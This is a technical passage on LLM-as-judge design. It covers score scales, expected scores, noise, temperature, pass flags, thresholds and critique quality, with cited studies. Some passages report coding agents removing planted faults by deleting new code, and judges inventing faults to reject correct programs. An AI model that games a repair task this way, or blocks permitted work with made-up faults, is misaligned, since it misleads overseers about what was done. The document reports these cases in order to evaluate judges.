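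Noise can also be much smaller. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell if a document is up to date, reran some of its prompts. This changed 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 scores, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's. The full rate may be somewhat higher, since not every prompt was rerun. Noise rates vary too much to subtract a typical one from Kim and colleagues' result.

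Random errors would mostly cancel out over 500 answers, so the scale very probably caused the 9.1-point fall in the Arena-Hard average. It very probably also caused the cluster of scores at 7.0. The cause is less clear for the one in ten scores that changed between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, because noise alone may have changed some of them.

The prompts also asked for only a number. The range might affect a judge's scores less if the judge writes suggestions first or has a description of each level. Kim and colleagues leave rubrics as an open question.

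### Using the probabilities behind the score

A program that can read the token probabilities can calculate an expected score, also called a soft score. It multiplies each possible score s by its probability p(s) and adds up the results:

expected score = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose a judge scores two summaries out of 10, with these probabilities:

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
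|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Summary B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 7 | 7.3 |

Summary A's expected score is 5 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.45 + 8 × 0.15 = 6.6. At temperature 0 both summaries get a 7, so they tie. By expected score, B is ahead by 0.7. If we drew one score for each at temperature 1, B would be ahead only 54% of the time, with a tie 32% of the time and A ahead 14% of the time.

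G-Eval introduced this kind of scoring for judge models in 2023. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes how G-Eval drew 20 scores from GPT-4 at temperature 1 and combined them. Reading the probabilities directly takes only one call, but some hosted services don't provide them. If a model writes 10 as two tokens, the probability of the token `1` covers both a score of 1 and the start of a 10. A scale of 1 to 5 avoids this problem.

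When the judge writes its suggestions before its score, the expected score reflects only its uncertainty about which score to give after that one critique. Measuring how often the judge would find the wrong patient number requires repeated calls.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared soft scores with hard scores (the single most likely score). It tested six small open models on five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and measured Spearman correlation with human ratings. This correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the outputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Soft scores correlated more strongly with human ratings in most of the usable runs.

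They also trained a small program to combine the six judges' scores into one. The average correlation was 0.263 with hard scores as input, 0.310 with soft scores and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the probabilities, such as how spread out they were, raised it to 0.378. These gains came from combining six judges with a program trained on human ratings, so a developer with one judge shouldn't expect the same improvement. Still, they show that reducing a judge's output to a single integer loses usable information.

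The expected score also discards information. If a judge gives a 3 and a 9 equal probability, the expected score is 6, the same as if it had put all the probability on 6. For the trial summary, the split could reflect uncertainty about whether the patient number is wrong. A developer who logs the probabilities can send such cases to a person.

### What the judge's activations add

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for information in judge models that their scores leave out. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B, rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Just before each rating, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model,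 on 1,280 of the summaries to predict expert ratings from a few dozen features of those activations, and tested it on the other 320.

The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but treats a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement. For coherence, alpha was 0.50 for Gemma's scores and 0.68 for its probe, and 0.59 for Qwen's scores and 0.68 for its probe. For fluency, the judges' scores agreed with the experts less than chance would predict (−0.42 and −0.11), while the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60. The exception was Gemma on consistency, the criterion that a wrong patient number would violate, where its reported score reached 0.64 and its probe 0.56.

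The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from 1,280 expert ratings and the judges saw none. Some of the probes' gain may come from learning how these experts used the scale. The fluency prompt also asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judges may have marked down text that the experts accepted. The researchers also rounded the expected score to a whole number before comparing it, which would turn both 6.6 and 7.3 into a 7. A fairer test would include the unrounded score and a judge adjusted to the same expert ratings. Even so, the activations contain information about quality that the rounded score loses. To use that information, a developer needs a model whose activations are accessible and expert ratings to train the probe.

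### Repeating the same call

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how often judges agree with themselves. They ran each of three open models three times on the same prompts with the same settings. When the models marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent with an article, alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On the harder task of choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

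In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks, repeating each call 50 times. Scores out of 10 for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2. By that measure, if one answer gets a single score of 8 and another gets a 9, that is not good evidence that the second is better.

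Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variation in scores to noise. That share is high partly because the answers were so alike, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4. A set that included bad answers would have more real variation, so noise would make up a smaller share. The ±1.2 margin applies more easily to other work, but scores so close to the maximum have little room to vary upwards, so the margin could be wider in the middle of the scale.

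Noise can change the result of a whole evaluation. In *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for judges of serial drama scripts, three identical runs of one scoring prompt ranged in accuracy from 50.0% to 64.0%. Two other prompts stayed between 51.8% and 57.0%, so the first prompt could look like the best or the worst of the three, depending on the run.

Averages over many outputs are steadier. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 examples per task ten times. The uncertainty in the averages was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

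*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports an audit in which judges on shared hosted services failed a reliability test fixed in advance. The test was stricter than asking a judge to repeat an integer score. Each judge had to rank ten candidates, and the main measure was whether the full order matched. Swapping two neighbours counted as a disagreement, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for scores.

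### What temperature 0 fixes

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling, which is often the largest source of run-to-run variation. In Sunkavalli's essay test, sampling at temperature 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the judge. Yagubyan also had the judges choose between paired answers and counted how often a verdict differed from the most common one. Temperature 0 cut that rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

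The remaining variation probably comes from how services run models, and Yagubyan names batch processing and rounding as likely causes. A service processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch can affect the order in which a computer adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change a token's probability very slightly. If 7 and 8 are almost equally likely, that can change the score. A small change earlier in the critique can also change the rest of the text.

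The effect varies widely between models and tasks:

- **Yes/no verdicts:** Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 judges five times at temperature 0, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%.
- **Law essays:** In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), alpha across three runs on Thai bar-exam answers was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The test covered only 15 cases.
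- **Physics:** In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), 89% to 94% of marks on curriculum questions were identical in all five runs. For essays marked out of 20, only about 10% were identical across runs. Two companies hosted the essay runs, which may explain part of the difference.

Developers can't always set the temperature. For three of the judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, the service set the temperature and didn't report it. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) recommends that teams running safety evaluations track disagreement between graders alongside the scores, instead of assuming a temperature setting has removed it.

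A stable score can still be wrong. Sunkavalli found that each judge was about as severe at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate with sampling off than in an average sampled run. In the worked example, the judge gives both summaries A and B a 7 every time at temperature 0, which hides the difference between them.

Temperature 0 also doesn't keep a judge consistent when a request is reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares how often 25 judges agree with themselves when the wording of a request changes and when it stays the same. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, with the largest drop, 0.181, on the task with an ordered scale and the next largest at 0.057. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a judge can become steadier across repeated calls while becoming less steady across rewordings, so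 a developer who repeats one prompt ten times hasn't tested how the judge handles rewording.

### How many levels, and how many calls

Judges agree more easily when a scale has fewer levels. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, compared rubrics with 5 to 10 points using 30 samples and three judges. The 5-point version had the highest agreement and the lowest variation. But exact agreement is more likely to happen by chance with fewer levels, and three judges can agree on a wrong score.

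A scale with more levels can preserve distinctions that a shorter one loses. In Liu and colleagues' tests, each of the five ranges did best for at least one combination of model and dataset. Across 24 combinations, the average correlation between soft scores and human ratings was 0.181 on a 1–10 scale and 0.149 on a 1–5 scale. Using labelled examples to pick the range and scoring method for each combination raised the average to only 0.187. A 1–10 scale is therefore a reasonable choice for ranking drafts, particularly with expected scores.

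For a score that people or code will read on its own, a few levels with written meanings are easier to check. A scale for the trial summaries could look like this:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every fact matches the report, and no main result is missing |
| 4 | Every fact matches, but a minor detail is missing |
| 3 | Every fact matches, but a main result is missing |
| 2 | A secondary fact is wrong |
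| 1 | A central fact is wrong, such as the number of patients |

A judge that detects the 420 now has to give a 1, however well the summary reads. On the undefined 1–10 scale, it could report the error and still give an 8 for clear writing. The descriptions also let a human reader dispute a particular score, because the reader and the judge use the same definition.

Even with descriptions, though, a judge can miss the error, and clearer wording can increase agreement between judges without improving their accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with 129,770 judge requests in which clarifying the rubrics without using human labels made the judges agree more with one another but not with people.

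The number of calls needed depends on how the score will be used. Averaging n independent calls divides the margin of error by √n, so Yagubyan's ±1.2 falls to ±0.6 with four calls and ±0.4 with nine. Telling summaries A and B apart with 95% confidence would take about eleven calls per summary at temperature 1. At temperature 0, repeated calls mostly return the same score, so averaging them adds little.

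Averaging cannot remove an error that the judge makes every time. Sunkavalli found that repeated marking made the marks more stable but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier, however, found a small gain from taking the majority of three yes/no verdicts. Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, rose from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1. That gain may justify running the judge three times when a single verdict matters a great deal.

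On a fixed budget, a developer comparing two prompts usually learns more from scoring extra drafts than from scoring the same drafts again. With 300 calls, scoring 150 drafts from each prompt once gives a more precise comparison than scoring 50 from each three times, because the larger sample averages out differences between drafts as well as noise in the judge. Repeated calls make more sense when the decision concerns one draft. The program can then start with three calls and make more only if the scores disagree.

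## Setting the pass flag

The program needs a true or false value, not just a score, to decide whether the trial summary goes out. Either the judge or ordinary code can set that value.

### Three ways to get the flag

The simplest way to set the pass flag is to let the judge write it, as in the `Critique` class. The judge can then consider faults the developer didn't foresee. But unless the prompt defines a pass, nobody can see what standard the judge applied.

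The judge can also return only a score, and code sets the pass flag by comparing that score with a threshold. Spring's example does this in one line, `evaluation.rating() >= this.successRating`. The developer can then change the threshold without editing the prompt, and apply the new threshold to old critiques without calling the judge again.

The remaining option is to score several criteria separately and set a minimum for each. Suppose the judge rates the summary with the wrong patient number like this:

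```python
scores   = {"accuracy": 4, "coverage": 9, "clarity": 10}
minimums = {"accuracy": 9, "coverage": 7, "clarity": 6}

passed = all(scores[c] >= minimums[c] for c in minimums)
```

The summary averages 7.7, so it would be published if the only requirement were an average of at least 7. The minimum scores prevent this, because good coverage and clear writing can't make up for a false central fact.

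If a rubric lists criteria but not how to trade them off, the judge has to choose a trade-off itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where the judge gives a firm verdict that the rubric doesn't determine, without stating the extra assumption it needed. The paper also points out that such a judge can still agree closely with human evaluators. Minimum scores, which Anthropic has also used, put the trade-off in the code.

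Each added criterion gives the judge another chance to fail good work. If a judge wrongly fails good summaries 5% of the time on each of three criteria, independently, it fails about 14% of them. Minimum scores therefore make most sense for faults that should block publication by themselves.

Code can check some criteria without a judge. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents in regulated industries, using code to check criteria such as the order of steps and a judge to check criteria such as misleading promises. In 466 runs, the agent reached the right result but broke the required procedure. The judge alone caught 329 of these runs, code alone caught 38, and both caught 99.

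### When the flag contradicts the score

A judge that writes both fields can return this:

```json
{"suggestions": ["Correct the number of patients"], "score": 4, "passed": true}
```

The schema accepts it, with or without constrained decoding, because each field is valid on its own. A more elaborate schema could allow `true` only with scores of 7 or more, if the service supports such conditions. But the score would then determine the flag, and code could set the flag more simply.

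A validation rule can compare the two fields after the judge has replied:

```python
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field, model_validator

class Critique(BaseModel):
    suggestions: list[str]
    score: int = Field(ge=1, le=10)
    passed: bool

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def flag_matches_score(self):
        if self.passed != (self.score >= 7):
            raise ValueError("passed must be true exactly when score >= 7")
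        return self
```

The rule detects the contradiction but doesn't show which field is right. On a retry, the judge may change the flag to `false` or raise the score to 7. Counting a contradictory critique as a fail or sending it to a person is safer than retrying. A developer who trusts the score more can remove `passed` from the schema and compute it from the score.

No published study appears to have measured how often a judge's pass flag contradicts its own score. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) did measure how often a judge's scores for two answers conflict with its choice between them. The rate was 23.32% for Llama-3.1-70B, and using expected scores on a finer scale reduced it to 14.89%. However, the measure counts as a conflict every pair in which the judge gave equal scores and then preferred one answer, which can happen simply because a five-point scale is coarse.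 The judge also gave the scores and the choice in separate calls. A flag and a score in the same critique should conflict less often, because the judge can see the first when it writes the second.

The CXBench judge returns an overall flag and a list of findings, each with its own flag. Code then sets the overall flag to false if any finding fails and to true if all of them pass. This changed 2 of 840 verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 720 from GPT-6 Astra. Setting the flag to true is risky for a gate, though, because the judge may have failed the run for a reason it didn't list. It would be safer for the code to change the flag only from true to false.

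Consistency is also much easier to achieve than accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts with an expert's on 120 runs. The judge was wrong on 14, and 10 of those errors were false passes.

Comparing flags and scores also misses cases where the written critique contradicts them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge named a student's key error and still gave too high a score. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When they wrongly took a side on mixed evidence, their own lists usually included evidence against the verdict. To let code detect such contradictions, a developer can have the judge label each fault as critical or minor, and fail any output with a critical fault.

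### Fourteen judges and 366 student programs

A flag can agree with the rest of the critique and still be too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore, measured this leniency. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and then each model judged the feedback from all fourteen. Human experts checked every piece of feedback from six of the models and labelled about 7.5% of it invalid, for instance because it suggested a wrong fix or mentioned code that wasn't in the program.

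Most of the judges had a true positive rate (TPR) above 96%, but their true negative rates (TNR) were typically below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, at 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, at 83.8%. The judges were lenient even though the prompt required a written analysis before each verdict. The prompt also presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's work, which may have made the judges more trusting, although it included a warning that the feedback might be invalid.

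Overall agreement hides this problem because so little of the feedback was bad. With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, a judge would agree with the experts on about 91% of items:

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 ≈ 0.91

A judge that passed everything unread would score 92.5% on agreement. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score only about 82%, although it caught more than twice as much bad feedback as a typical judge. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would reject the one that was best at finding errors.

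*Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model of leniency. The judge applies the criteria correctly with probability P_c, and otherwise guesses, passing the output with probability P₊:

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

Adding the two equations gives P_c = TPR + TNR − 1. For the judge of the 100 trial summaries, with a TPR of 0.94 and a TNR of 0.25, P_c is 0.19 and P₊ is about 0.93. In this model, the judge applies the criteria to about one summary in five and passes nearly all the others. Real judges don't divide their work so neatly, but the model shows that a judge can reach a TPR of 0.94 while checking few of the summaries.

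Majority voting made the judges no better at catching bad feedback. The majority's TNR was 19.2%, since a vote among lenient judges is usually lenient. The judges also tended to miss the same errors. If each had independently caught a quarter of the bad feedback, less than 2% would have got past all fourteen, but more than a quarter did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that panels of judges did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

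Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejected feedback if at least four of the fourteen judges called it invalid. This raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. They then compared methods for estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid:

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing malformed verdicts | 4.8 |
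| Veto by four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 |

The repair mattered so much because 9.7% of the verdicts had missing or mismatched JSON fields, and a missing vote could not count towards the eight an item needed to pass. The regression estimates each judge's TPR and TNR, and each model's share of valid feedback, from the pass rates and the human labels. It needs those labels, because without any its largest error was 15.8 points.

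The regression corrects the estimated share of good outputs but can't identify which outputs are bad. A gate needs a decision on each output, so it would have to use a single judge or a vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the bad feedback, against 30.9% for the veto, but it also rejected about 16% of the good feedback, against 4.5% for the veto. Setting the veto at four votes also required human labels.

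These judges all date from 2025 or earlier and had the same task. Other judges are strict. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 292 labelled attempts to combine conflicting versions of a program. It passed none of the bad ones but failed about 35% of the good ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is lenient or strict without testing it on the task.

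### What a lenient flag buys

The value of a gate depends on how many outputs are bad before they reach it. If b is that share, the share of bad outputs among those that pass is:

b × (1 − TNR) / [b × (1 − TNR) + (1 − b) × TPR]

The table applies this to the example judge and to a stricter one, both with a TPR of 0.94.

| Bad before the gate | Bad among passes, TNR 0.25 | Bad among passes, TNR 0.75 |
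|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 44% | 21% |
| 80% | 76% | 52% |

The lenient judge barely changes the share in any row, because its gate multiplies the ratio of bad to good outputs by (1 − TNR) / TPR, or about 0.8. A gate that passed everything would multiply it by 1.

A high TNR doesn't guarantee that the outputs a judge passes are good, either. The CXBench judge failed 83 of the 93 runs that the expert failed, a TNR of 0.89. Yet 10 of the 33 runs it passed were bad, because more than three-quarters of all the runs were bad. These figures also assume one attempt per output, and a loop that resubmits bad drafts gives them more chances to pass.

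### Choosing a threshold from labelled outputs

A rubric may define 7 as acceptable, but a judge model may not give a 7 to the same answers a person would. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. On the nine-point scale, 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The workers gave 61.1% of the answers a 7 or more, while individual judges did so for anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%. Of the 33 judges, 29 gave lower average scores than the workers.

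A judge can nearly match the workers' average score, or rank answers in the same order, and still accept a different number of them. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, but its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points higher. Its scores were less spread out, so more of them fell close to the threshold. In an example from Lyu and Thompson, a judge ranks five summaries in the same order as a worker but scores each one 4 points lower, so the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none.

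A better way is to try each threshold on labelled outputs and add up the mistakes, weighted by how serious they are. Suppose the judge's scores for the 100 trial summaries produce the counts below. The last three columns treat a false pass as 1, 3 or 10 times as serious as a false fail.

| Lowest passing score | Good summaries failed | Bad summaries passed | Cost at 1 to 1 | Cost at 3 to 1 | Cost at 10 to 1 |
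|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gate) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 21 | 57 | 183 |
| 7 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 155 |
| 8 | 14 | 9 | 23 | 41 | 104 |
| 9 | 34 | 3 | 37 | 43 | 64 |
| 10 | 66 | 1 | 67 | 69 | 76 |

If passing a bad summary counts the same as failing a good one, a threshold of 7 is no better than having no gate. If it counts three times as much, the best threshold is 8, and if it counts ten times as much, the best is 9. The difference comes from the summaries that scored exactly 8, of which 20 are good and 6 are bad. Failing them all gives a penalty of 20, while passing them all gives a penalty of 18 at three times the weight and 60 at ten times.

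A false fail adds model calls and delay, and the revision may damage a good draft. The harm from a false pass depends on who relies on the summary. A wrong patient count does less harm in a private reading list than in a treatment guideline.

The labelled set also needs the same share of bad outputs as real use, or the developer has to adjust for the difference. The expected cost per output is:

b × (1 − TNR) × cost of a false pass + (1 − b) × (1 − TPR) × cost of a false fail

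If only 5% of summaries are bad in real use, the best threshold at 10 to 1 falls from 9 to 8, because there are fewer false passes to prevent. The choice between 8 and 9 also depends on only six bad summaries, a small sample, so the developer should check the chosen threshold on labelled outputs that weren't used to choose it.

If the judge writes only a flag, a developer with access to token probabilities can still set a threshold. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes dividing the probability of yes by the total probability of yes and no. At temperature 0, the written flag is `true` whenever this score is above 0.5. The score in the earlier masking example was 0.87, so a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped the faulty summary. The default of 0.5 can be a poor choice even when the probabilities are informative. In arithmetic tests in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), correct answers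 generally scored higher than wrong ones, but a threshold of 0.5 accepted more than one candidate answer on 55 of 200 menus.

Two thresholds allow a third outcome, human review. With the counts above, the program could publish summaries scoring 9 or 10, send those scoring 7 or 8 to a person, and return the rest for revision. The person would read 41 summaries, 12 of them bad, and the program would publish only 3 bad ones without human review.

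*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) presents a more formal method, which uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold for the judge so that the error rate among its verdicts stays below a chosen limit. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and if that doesn't help, the case goes to a person. The limit applies to wrong passes and wrong fails combined, so it gives weak protection against wrong passes when bad outputs are rare. For example, if 4% of outputs are bad, a judge that passes everything meets a 5% limit.

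### When to set the threshold again

A threshold is valid only for the model, prompt and scale that produced the scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompts. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, so an unchanged threshold would let more proposals through. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific reasons for each.

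A new threshold can correct the first kind of change but not the second, because no threshold can separate proposals with identical scores. Moving the threshold also won't restore the old selection if the new version ranks the proposals in a different order. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples before the new version goes into use, to find out which kind of change has occurred.

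Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that different prompts raised or lowered two judges' scores but had little effect on their rankings. A pass flag is less sensitive to the prompt's wording than the score behind it. When *JudgeSense* reduced five-point ratings to high (4 or 5) and low, the loss of agreement caused by rewording fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Rewording would still change the flag for some outputs near the threshold.

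Converting the threshold arithmetically doesn't work when the scale changes. A judge that gives an answer 4 out of 5 may not give the same answer 8 out of 10, as Kim and colleagues found with their thirteen scales.

Developers can reset the threshold without labelling everything again. In Sunkavalli's essay tests, 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that recalibration could fix. Regularly rescoring the same 20 essays caught four of the five shifts between model versions. Developers should save the old version's scores for such a set while they can, since one provider withdrew access to a model version during the study.

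## Getting suggestions that name real faults

When the trial summary fails, the program puts the suggestions into the prompt for the next draft. The first critique suggested only shortening the second sentence, so a model could follow it exactly and still report 420 patients.

### True, trivial and invented faults

A suggestion is useful if the fault is real, the fault matters and the fix improves the text. A judge might make these five suggestions about the summary:

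| Suggestion | Is the fault real? | Does it matter? | Would the fix help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the second sentence | Yes | Barely | A little |
| Write "weeks" instead of "wks" | Yes | Barely | A little |
| Remove the unsupported claim that the trial was randomised | No, the report supports it | No | No, it deletes a true fact |
| Remove the wrong number of patients | Yes | Yes | Partly, but readers no longer learn the trial's size |
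| Change 420 patients to 240 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Precision is the share of suggestions that name a real fault, and recall is the share of real faults that the suggestions name. Suppose the summary has ten real faults, nine in style and one wrong patient number, and the judge lists only the nine style faults. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 90%, but it has missed the fault that misinforms readers.

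Something similar happens in code review. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran review tools on 174 real code changes, each of which had introduced a known bug. Judge models then sorted the comments into those that found the bug, those that made another valid point, and noise. For Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% of comments were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Some of the other comments may have named real bugs that the benchmark didn't label. The 78.0% is probably too high, because the prompt told the judges to call a comment valid unless it was really annoying or unhelpful.

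A fix can also remove a real fault and leave the output worse. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted faults in 25 code changes and had coding agents repair them. Working alone, Claude Fable 5.1 removed the faults by deleting newly added code in 44 of 125 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 31 runs when working alone, in 29 when an external checker gave it each fault's location and a goal for the repair, and in 2 when the checker also reported deleted files. Wynter's company makes the checker, so an independent test would be useful. For the summary, the equivalent check is that the new draft still gives a number of patients.

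### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A judge may recognise that something is wrong without being able to say what. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with models trained to write and criticise summaries. They compared how well a model could write a good summary, recognise a flawed one with a yes or no, and explain the flaw.

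To put these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two summaries and picked one, using either the model's yes/no scores or its written critiques. People checked whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The yes/no scores led to better summaries, which suggests that the models recognised flaws they didn't explain. Larger models did not close the gap. However, the written critiques did better on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions.

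The researchers point out that the gap on summaries might also arise because a model recognises the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed, without knowing what is wrong with this one. Either way, a judge that returns `"passed": false` with an empty list of suggestions can still have some basis for the verdict. Code that rejects this critique and asks again pushes the judge to invent a fault, so it is safer to send the summary to a person.

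The critiques still helped people find errors. For part of the test, people wrote misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. Most of the additional points they made were minor, but they also found more serious ones.

### More faults found, more faults invented

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers could check every critique for a known fault. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than the reviewers did.

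Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total:

total = predicted human rating + λ × number of quoted passages

Each quoted passage came with a comment on what was wrong with it. A larger λ favours longer critiques. If λ is 0.5, one more comment should be included only if it lowers the predicted rating by less than 0.5. The researchers could use λ to set the balance between length and predicted rating, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training other models.

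Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some of them, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. Having a person remove bad suggestions can therefore improve precision without losing much recall.

Newer review tools face a similar trade-off. In *CR-Bench*, the first version of their benchmark, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to catch every hidden issue can produce many spurious findings for each real one. But in the second version, asking a model to revise its own review raised both the share of known bugs it found and the share of useful comments, for all four models tested. The revision prompt told the model that its earlier review had probably missed bugs and that it should keep doubtful findings. Every code change in the benchmark contained a bug, however, so the result doesn't show how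 many faults the same prompt would lead a model to report in clean code.

Even with this second look, the best systems found only about a third of the known bugs. GPT-5.2 was the strongest model in that test, so current models may do better. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives another reason to test on real work. Its five models reached an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic examples and 0.066 on real code changes. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A judge that catches planted errors in short trial summaries may do much worse on long ones with natural errors.

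### A list that has to contain something

The `suggestions: list[str]` field allows an empty list, but a developer who always wants advice could set a minimum length of one. A constrained decoder then enforces this rule by preventing the judge from closing the list right after opening it. If the judge gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.95 and the quotation mark that starts a suggestion 0.05, blocking the bracket raises the quotation mark's probability to 1. The judge then has to report a fault, which it would otherwise have done only 5% of the time.

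If the judge had to make one suggestion for each of the 100 trial summaries, 80 of the suggestions would be about summaries that the human reader passed. Even if it found the real error in all 20 bad summaries, most of its suggestions would name trivial or invented faults.

No published experiment appears to have tested this reasoning by giving judges the same work with a required list and with an optional one. The closest evidence comes from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which varied the prompt instead of the schema. Five models were asked whether programs met their written requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the results on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

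| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
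| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix than when it asked for a verdict alone. The increase was very large for GPT-4o and much smaller for Claude and Gemini. The models could have answered yes and skipped the other steps, so just being asked for a fix seems to have made them stricter. They also accepted fewer buggy programs, which may justify the extra rejections when a false pass does serious harm.

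Most of the invented faults concerned correctness rather than style. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2% claimed an error in the program's logic. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the task didn't contain, and 13.2% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" where the task needed "less than or equal to".

Newer agents also find things to change in correct work. Wynter asked three models to review five correct code changes and fix any problems, with five runs per change for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. When Haiku and Sonnet instead received comments from GitHub Copilot's code review, each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

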